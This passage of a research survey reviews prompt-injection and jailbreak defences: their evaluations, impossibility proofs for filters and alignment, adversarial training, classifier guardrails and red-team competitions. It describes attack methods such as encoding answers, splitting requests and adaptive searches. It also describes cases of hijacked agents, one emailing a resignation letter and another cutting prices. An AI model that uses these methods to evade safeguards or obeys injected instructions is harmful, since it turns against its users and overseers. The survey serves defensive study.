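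Zverev and colleagues applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 examples of ordinary instructions, none of them attacks. They then placed a stray instruction either among the real instructions or in the data, and scored each model on whether it followed the stray instruction only when it was among the real ones. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models with ordinary embeddings, and general usefulness changed little.

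Resistance to prompt injection improved less evenly. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in other material, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On two harder sets of attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The reductions differed widely between models. On the first harder set, attack success fell from 33.4% to 9.6% against Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% against Llama 3.1 8B.

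Two further tests help explain the improvement. In the first, the researchers gave the injected words instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often, so the type of embedding does affect its behaviour. The second test examined ISE, an older method that adds a learned list of numbers to the embedding of each data token. A classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of an ISE model, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about what it achieved on an ordinary model. ISE also gave almost no protection against injected instructions on average. This supports the view of Ye and colleagues that a boundary has to survive inside the network.

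The Llama 3.1 8B result, however, is a problem for the rest of their account. With the rotated embeddings, a classifier could tell that model's instructions from its data perfectly from the start, and better than in the other designs throughout. Yet the model still followed about two injections in five on the harder set. Ye and colleagues describe prompt injection as a failure to perceive roles rather than respect them, but here the information about the source was present and the model often acted against it. Training that rewards respect for the mark might close the gap, since Zverev and colleagues deliberately left it out. They also tested only single exchanges and fixed sets of attacks, so the results don't show how the design would hold up against attacks tailored to it.

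### Training models to keep instructions and data apart

StruQ and SecAlign train the model to respect a boundary between instructions and data, without changing the network's design. Both reserve special markers for this boundary, and a filter removes any copies of those markers from untrusted text. StruQ trains the model on clean examples, in which it should follow the user's instruction, and on contaminated ones, in which it should ignore a second instruction hidden in the data. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to contaminated examples, one following the user and the other following the injection, and trains the model to make the first more probable relative to the second.

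In early tests, known hand-written attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time against either defence. SecAlign also resisted an automated search that uses the model's weights to find effective wording. The same search had succeeded against undefended models 89% and 97% of the time. *SecAlign* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, took these results as a hint that it may be possible to secure LLMs against prompt injection.

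Nine months later Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested both defences with an adaptive attack that used knowledge of these models' inner workings. It succeeded against SecAlign 75% of the time on a Mistral model and 57% on a Llama 3 model, and its success rate reached 80% in some tests. A separate evaluation, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), found a smaller effect. Adapting the automated search to the defences raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark, while adapting a hand-written attack did not improve it.

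Pandya and colleagues assumed an attacker with the model's weights and full knowledge of the text around the injection, which they concede is often unrealistic. Someone attacking a closed model through a web page has neither. But the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had tested their defences under the same assumption, so the comparison is fair, and attackers of open-weight models do have the weights. The near-zero rates had measured resistance to the attacks available at the time. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that resistance builds gradually during this kind of training, with early versions of the model nearly as vulnerable as before. One would expect this of a learned tendency, which a determined attacker can work against, but not of a complete remedy like the parameterised query.

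The original tests also limited attackers to adding 20 tokens to an injected instruction. Pandya and colleagues allowed up to 35 and found that success generally rose with length, even for the older automated search that SecAlign had resisted. An ordinary web page or email can hold thousands of tokens without anyone noticing.

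## Mathematical arguments that perfect security is impossible

Experiments can show that current defences fail, but they can't rule out a better one in the future. A mathematical proof could, and researchers have published several since 2022. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the defender and the attacker, so it no longer applies if a developer can make one of them false. Most of the proofs also show only that some attack exists, not that anyone could find it.

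### A bad component and a long enough prompt

Training can make bad behaviour very rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring back any bad behaviour that remains.

They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋). Before the user types anything, the bad component has a small weight α, so the probability of any text s is

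P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s).

Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The proof assumes that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever text came before. It also assumes that the two components stay distinguishable: when the bad component writes a sentence, the logarithm of the ratio of that sentence's probability under the bad component to its probability under the good one must average more than β, however long the text already is.

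The theorem states that for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the bad component is writing are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If the prompt is text that the bad component would typically write, each sentence multiplies those odds by roughly e^β or more. The odds grow exponentially, so they overtake any starting weight α above zero.

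For the Llama family and traits such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. The values that most favour the defender are ln(1/α) = 30, which makes α about one in ten trillion, and β = 5. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 ≈ 6.7, so the attacker needs seven sentences. If the developer made the bad component another million times rarer, the attacker would need about three more. Having the model write a hundred answers and releasing the best-behaved one would add less than one sentence.

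Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's output. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". The theorem doesn't cover, for example, a model whose every sentence has a 1% chance of being rude regardless of what came before, because such a model contains no component that stays rude and keeps a fixed weight. Rudeness has a finite probability in that model, but no prompt can make it more likely. Real LLMs do respond to context and can take on a persona, so the mixture is a plausible description of tone and attitude.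 The experiments covered agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and they don't show how well the mixture describes a refusal to help with a weapon.

The theorem also applies only to models whose weights and internal workings stay fixed while they answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest controlling the model as it runs, for example by altering its activations. A developer can also screen the answer before the user sees it.

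### Why no filter can judge every text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, to show that filters have limits too. The theorem states that if some programs have a given behavior, such as deleting a user's files, and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behavior. Formally, if L(M) is the set of inputs that a program M accepts, and 𝒫 is a collection of such sets that includes those of some programs but not all, then {M : L(M) ∈ 𝒫} is undecidable. LLMs write programs, and by this theorem no filter can block all the harmful ones while allowing all the harmless ones.

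No algorithm can always determine correctly whether a program is harmful. For any harmless program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and does something harmful once Q has finished. The new program is harmful only if Q eventually stops. An algorithm that could always identify harm could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

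Rice's theorem concerns only what a program does. Questions about how it is written can be easy to answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Checking a finite system can still be impractical. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yao that verifying a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. For such problems, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

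Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which applies even to short texts. Suppose a model can put its answer into any code the user describes, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any harmless-looking answer could then stand for a forbidden one in some code. If the filter must block forbidden texts in every code the user might know, it has to block all answers or none. The argument fails if the filter can also read the request, because the request describes the code. It also assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do without extra tools.

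Even a filter that classified every answer correctly could fail to stop someone from combining harmless answers into something dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues write the forbidden result as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each part e is permitted and S is the structure that joins the parts. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that all have legitimate uses. If someone requests them in separate conversations, the filter never checks them together. Isaac Asimov had described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

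In the extreme case, a filter that lets through only two answers could leak anything, because the two answers can stand for 0 and 1. But at eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take about 16,000 requests, and a supplier would have a good chance of noticing. Someone combining larger parts must already know the structure S, and for some projects that is the hard part. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with user monitoring and controls on who can reach which data and tools. A developer could also restrict the model to answers approved in advance, but that would make the model much less useful.

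### Filters weaker than the model

Suppliers want filters to be cheap, so a filter is usually a smaller model than the one it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in computing power can be enough to defeat a filter that reads prompts. Let G be any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough (in technical terms, has high entropy). The theorem states that there exist a source of hostile prompts G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′, such that:

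- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes at least a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have had candidate puzzles since 1996 but have not proved that there is no shortcut to solving them. In the theorem, the attacker hides the hostile request in a puzzle that looks like ordinary text, and only the model runs long enough to solve it.

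This shows that some model defeats every filter that uses little computation, but not that every model does. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ may behave in a contrived way, yet they conclude that filtering harmful prompts without access to the model's internals is "in principle, impossible". That conclusion is too strong, because their theorem doesn't cover a model that doesn't unlock hidden messages. They argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. An ordinary LLM could also plausibly have a milder version of the weakness, if it can read an encoded request that a small filter cannot.

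The theorem does not apply to a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would have to make such a filter trustworthy, and could then use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to answer yes or no, so it can do less harm, and a developer could train a second copy of the same model for the job. The main drawback is that every request would need roughly twice the computation. The theorem also does not apply to filters that read the model's activations, because it covers only filters that observe the model from outside.

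Ball and colleagues also prove results in which a stronger filter doesn't help. In two of them, the model cooperates with attackers by sharing a secret key with them or by having a public key they can use. That might describe a sabotaged model, but not one whose supplier is trying to make it safe. Another result concerns filters that read the model's answers. For every model, there is a similar model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful outputs from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

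### Hostile training data

An attacker can also act before the model exists, by planting text where developers will use it for training, which is called data poisoning. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can't have both high accuracy and strong security, because the most accurate models memorise much of their training data and there isn't enough trustworthy text to train them on. English Wikipedia had about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce a million billion in a decade. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google model.

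Training repeatedly averages the adjustments that different people's text calls for, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues study the security of averages. Suppose that N people each supply a list of d numbers, treated as a vector of length at most Δ, and that f of the people are hostile. No method can guarantee to estimate the honest people's average with a squared error of at most

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²).

In the proof, f of the N people send a vector of length Δ and everyone else sends its opposite. The f dissenters may be the attackers, or they may be honest people with unusual views while the attackers hide in the majority. The data are the same either way, but the average of the honest vectors differs by 2fΔ/(N − f), so any estimate must be wrong by at least half that distance in one of the two cases.

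El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion parameters and one hostile user in a thousand, for which the squared error can't be forced below about a million. This is less alarming than it looks, because a squared error of a million is a distance of only a thousand, and the example takes Δ, the largest possible contribution, to be about √d, which is a million. If 0.1% of the contributors are hostile, they can therefore shift the average by about 0.1% of Δ. The theorem doesn't establish whether a well-chosen shift of that size would do serious damage or none.

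The paper also covers privacy, which concerns leaks of personal data rather than hostile prompts. A training method is differentially private if removing one person's data barely changes the resulting model. In the worst case, the squared error of any such method is at least proportional to dΔ²/N², ignoring logarithmic factors. If Δ is again about √d, an accurate model would need far more contributors than parameters, which is out of reach for a model with trillions of parameters.

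Both results depend on people's data differing greatly from one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that users would complete "vaccines are" in many ways, which makes malicious data harder to detect. Secure training is possible if most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. Developers could also certify who supplied the data, or accept a less accurate model.

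### Newer theorems about prompt injection and refusals

Three results from 2026 apply more directly to current defences. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability

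½ × (1 − TV).

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of internal numbers and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap. At TV = 0.98, the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the model's first step, since the word "the" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues simply assume overlap in later layers, which also use context.

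A developer can make that assumption false. The rotated embeddings of Zverev and colleagues did this in one Llama model, and they also violate the theorem's requirement that each token have a single shared embedding. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that model, but the model still wasn't secure, since it followed many injected instructions.

The last part of the proof is that training alone, on a finite number of examples, can't guarantee how a model will treat infinitely many ways of encoding the same message. A model that treats them all correctly could still exist. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which a separate program decides whether the model may use a tool, or in which separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text.

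Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, which is a program D that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) be a continuous score for how dangerous the model's response to prompt x is, with scores below a threshold τ counting as safe. If the possible prompts form one connected space, with both safe and dangerous prompts in it, no wrapper can do all of the following:

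- rewrite similar prompts in similar ways (continuity);
- leave every safe prompt unchanged, so that D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ;
- make every result safe, so that f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The reason is that on a gradual path from a safe prompt to a dangerous one, the wrapper changes nothing before the border, so by continuity it can't change the prompt on the border either. That prompt scores exactly τ, which is not below the threshold. With further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

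The theorem does not apply to a filter that blocks a prompt, because a refusal is a sudden jump rather than a gradual rewriting. Bhatt and colleagues also give a version for separate, countable prompts, in which a fully safe wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Refusing prompts does this, and it doesn't affect honest users if the merged prompts are attacks. A developer could also get around the basic theorem by setting a stricter threshold and accepting that the wrapper will alter some safe prompts. The paper lists training, output filters and human review as outside its scope.

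*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of the weights can meet one exact target on harmful inputs and a different exact target on benign ones. The proof treats the network as an analytic function, which is so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. A network that exactly matches the refusal target on harmful inputs must therefore match it on benign inputs too. However, developers don't need an exact match, and analytic functions can come as close as anyone likes to different targets in separate regions.

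### Finding an attack that exists

A system can be secure in practice even if an attack on it exists. Anyone who guesses a 128-bit encryption key can read the message it protects, but trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years, so banks rely on such keys every day.

LLMs also have too many possible prompts for an attacker to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens. But attackers can reuse tricks that worked on other models, learn from near misses or, if they have the weights, calculate which changes bring them closer to success. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a good cipher. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether classifiers could get the same kind of protection, so that attacks exist but take too much computation to find. It also cites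 earlier work showing that in one broad setting attackers can find such attacks efficiently.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) shows that for some tasks, a robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can find it under a standard model of computation. So a secure LLM might be possible in principle but infeasible to train.

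*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that can produce every possible output given the right input. An attacker with enough information and computing power could make such a network output anything, including harmful text. But a program that repeats its input can also output anything, and its user learns nothing from it. Similarly, if finding the right prompt requires knowing the forbidden answer, the attacker gains no new knowledge, though the attack may embarrass the supplier.

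Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a rough recipe for attack prompts, and these are short, so capping the length of prompts would be a poor defence. In the example above, the cap would have to be six sentences or fewer, and even that might fail, because the formula guarantees only that a prompt of the stated length works, and shorter ones may work too. A filter is more promising, because the attack prompt consists of text that a badly behaved model would write, which is what a filter looks for. The theorem shows that the prompt will change the model's behaviour, but not that it will get past a filter.

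None of these proofs implies that a prompt can extract knowledge the model lacks. If a model never learned how to make a particular poison, a prompt may bring out a component that complies, but its instructions will probably be wrong. This is the reasoning behind removing dangerous material from the training data. Removing it doesn't help much against prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants an ability that the user also needs, such as sending email.

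Mathematicians can also prove guarantees for defenders, and these are just as conditional. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a system will refuse a harmful request even after an attacker changes up to R of its tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. An older defence, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and combines the model's responses to the altered copies. Its guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed, but *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice. The attacks' success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed but didn't drop straight to zero, so the paper offers a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

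*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead limits the share of attacks that a filter misses. This limit holds if future attacks come from the same mix as the test data, and the paper states that the limit doesn't cover adaptive attackers. This is a serious gap, since real attackers change their methods when a filter blocks them.

### How ordinary software lives with undecidability

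In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that nobody can write a perfect virus detector. If someone had one, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector calls it clean, and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus. The detector would be wrong about this program in both cases.

People went on using antivirus software, which catches many viruses but misses some and sometimes flags a harmless file. They also limited what an infected program could do and kept backups. Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice, especially when their writers try to avoid detection. They also note that computer security often faces "unsolvable" problems and has standard ways to reduce the risks, such as the access controls and user monitoring they recommend for LLMs.

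Another way around undecidability is for a checker to reject any program it can't verify as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) leaves this option open, because a checker that may reject some safe programs can still guarantee that everything it accepts is safe. The Linux operating system has such a checker for small programs that users load into its core, and programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code to get it accepted. An agent could work similarly if a separate program blocked every action it couldn't verify, but the agent would then refuse some of its user's legitimate requests.

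Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an attack in which data sent to a program end up in memory where the computer runs them as code. Researchers described the problem in the early 1970s, and containing it took about three decades of layered defences. Some defences detected the damage or made it harder to exploit. Others removed the cause, such as processors from 2003 that could block anything stored as data from running, and programming languages that prevent the mistake. The comparison gives hope that layered defences can contain prompt injection, but less hope that they will do so soon. A processor can block data from running because programs rarely need to run data as code, whereas an LLM has to interpret a stranger's email to summarise it.

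## Training, screening and automated testing as defences

Nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every attack, so developers try to make successful attacks slow, expensive and rare. They train the model on examples of attacks, use other models to screen its inputs and outputs, and leave dangerous material out of the training data. Training and screening have both produced very good test results, but by the end of 2025 the UK government's testers had found a way past the defences of every system they had tried.

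### Training a model against an attacker

Adversarial training is a loop. Developers find attacks that work on the current model, train the model to carry on with its proper task in spite of them, and then look for attacks that work on the new version. In mathematical terms, they want the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E_x [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, x, a) ],

where x is a task, a is an attack from some set A, L measures how badly the model does, and E_x is the average over tasks. The inner part looks for the worst attack on the present weights. The outer part adjusts the weights to do as well as possible against it.

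The inner search is the hard part for language models. A program can quickly find a near-worst-case attack on an image classifier, because it can calculate the effect of changing each pixel by a tiny amount. Text comes in whole tokens, and as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Developers therefore have to make do with the best attacks they can find. Experience with images also suggests that training on a fixed set of old attacks isn't enough. Image classifiers gained meaningful protection only from training that kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

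OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to search for attacks on its Atlas browser. This attacker drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as though it had come across the text while working. The simulator returns a record of everything the agent did, including its reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again, several times, before committing to a final version. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the kinds of attack that succeeded.

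In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI used attacks found this way to retrain the agent and improve the monitoring around it. Its December 2025 account gives no attack success rates from before or after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became.

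OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger attacker and does give numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models, rewarding it for causing a genuine failure. Defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, since otherwise they could score perfectly by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. By the end it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

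OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers, using its own copy of the scenarios from a public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated version, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

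The training seems to have helped. Forged reasoning of the kind that Ye and colleagues studied worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. But OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and its most striking figure, a 0.05% failure rate, is for direct attacks by GPT-Red, the attacker used to train the model. An attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

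### Screening what goes in and comes out

A safety classifier can recognise and block dangerous text even when the main model doesn't resist an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to train such classifiers.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry was permitted, for example, while obtaining restricted chemicals was forbidden. An LLM without refusal training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers had these translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaking techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise harmful content in many forms. One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates the probability that the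 complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to show a success, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

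The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Its replacement, which guarded against questions on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. However, people had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, whereas the replacement's resistance to attack was measured with automated tests.

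Anthropic's further testing exposed weaknesses. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made no sense to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this gap for any filter that sees only the coded answer. Such tricks have a drawback for the attacker, because a model reasons less well when it has to handle disguises. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two of them with Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

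Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for ways to reduce this. In a two-stage version, a lightweight classifier screened everything and passed the most suspicious 10% to a better one. The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, like those Ye and colleagues used to measure roles. The probe reads activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

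The table compares the four designs. In it, an attack counts as a serious break if it got at least six of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
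| Two-stage | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost matters a good deal because a supplier is more likely to leave a cheap safeguard switched on. Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Some of the blocked requests may also have been dangerous, in which case the share of harmless requests refused would be even lower.

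There is less evidence about how well the final system resists attack. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on it over roughly 1,736 hours and achieved one serious break. At the older design's rate, three or four would be expected, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. None of the attackers found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version either, but a footnote in the paper discloses that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

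These classifiers look for a few subjects that hardly any honest user asks about in detail. This is easier than detecting prompt injections, where the forbidden action may be an ordinary one, such as sending an email. A supplier can also add a classifier for a new weakness after releasing a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A jailbreak can only extract information that the model absorbed from its training data or can infer. Developers can therefore search the training text for documents on dangerous subjects, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, and remove them before pre-training. They can then check that the trained model cannot answer questions on that subject but can still answer other questions about biology.

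The method appeals most for open-weight models, because their users can cheaply train away the refusals and leave out the supplier's filters. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data can keep a model from learning harmful skills while leaving benign ones intact, but says nobody yet knows how targeted or effective this can be in practice.

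Removing dangerous material from the training data will probably be only partly successful. A capable model may be able to reconstruct a missing step from ordinary textbooks, and an attacker who has the weights can train the model on the missing documents. An agent can also look things up. The same report describes models that retrieve genetic sequences from online databases with only general instructions about what to look for. Removing the data makes most sense where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, hard to find and of little use to anyone but an attacker.

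### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences have looked strong because their inventors tested them on old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. They used reinforcement learning, methods that calculate improvements from the model's weights, an automated search in which an LLM rewrites promising attacks, and a competition with more than 500 people. For most of the defences, the success rates originally reported for attacks were near zero.

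| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against the others |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
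| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% against Data Sentinel, up to 95% against MELON |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the accuracy with which the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.)

MELON tries to detect injected instructions by running the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still tries to take the same action, the instruction must have come from the outside material, and MELON raises an alarm. Without any information about MELON's design, the automated search beat it 76% of the time by finding injections that took effect only in the first run. When the search was given full details of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time.

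On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

This is strong evidence that researchers had been testing defences poorly. It is weaker evidence about how much protection a working product can offer, because Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a large amount of computing power and often let them see a filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence would hold but did not measure how much effort it took to break. They also accept that filters are worth having against unskilled attackers. The three defences that retrained the main model had trained it against fixed or weak attacks, whereas OpenAI's continuous contest between an attacker and its defenders is much closer to the training that had worked for images. Such a contest does not guarantee security, though, since Data Sentinel had trained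 its detector against adaptive attacks and still failed.

### Public competitions

Competitions test the models that people use against attackers motivated by a prize. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in spring 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several suppliers. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. For every type of forbidden behaviour tested on each model, at least one attack succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

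Gray Swan then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack was enough to break a model on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours. Most models failed on nearly all the behaviours with ten attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on prompt injection and set a harder goal. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, attackers succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5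 Pro and in 13 against Claude Opus 4.5.

Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas, even against the strongest models. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, whereas none of those that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

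The rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas someone writing a hostile web page usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, though they warn that even a low rate matters when agents read thousands of outside documents a day. Most of the models also ran without written reasoning, which may have made some of them more vulnerable.

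Gray Swan keeps repeating the exercise with new scenarios so that suppliers can't simply train against the old ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in June, July and August 2026, and describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form their suppliers deploy.

### How long an expert needs

Success rates don't show how much work went into an attack. The UK AI Security Institute has tried to measure this by timing its own experts as they look for universal jailbreaks. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that unlocked answers on biological misuse in the earlier system. Doing the same in the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

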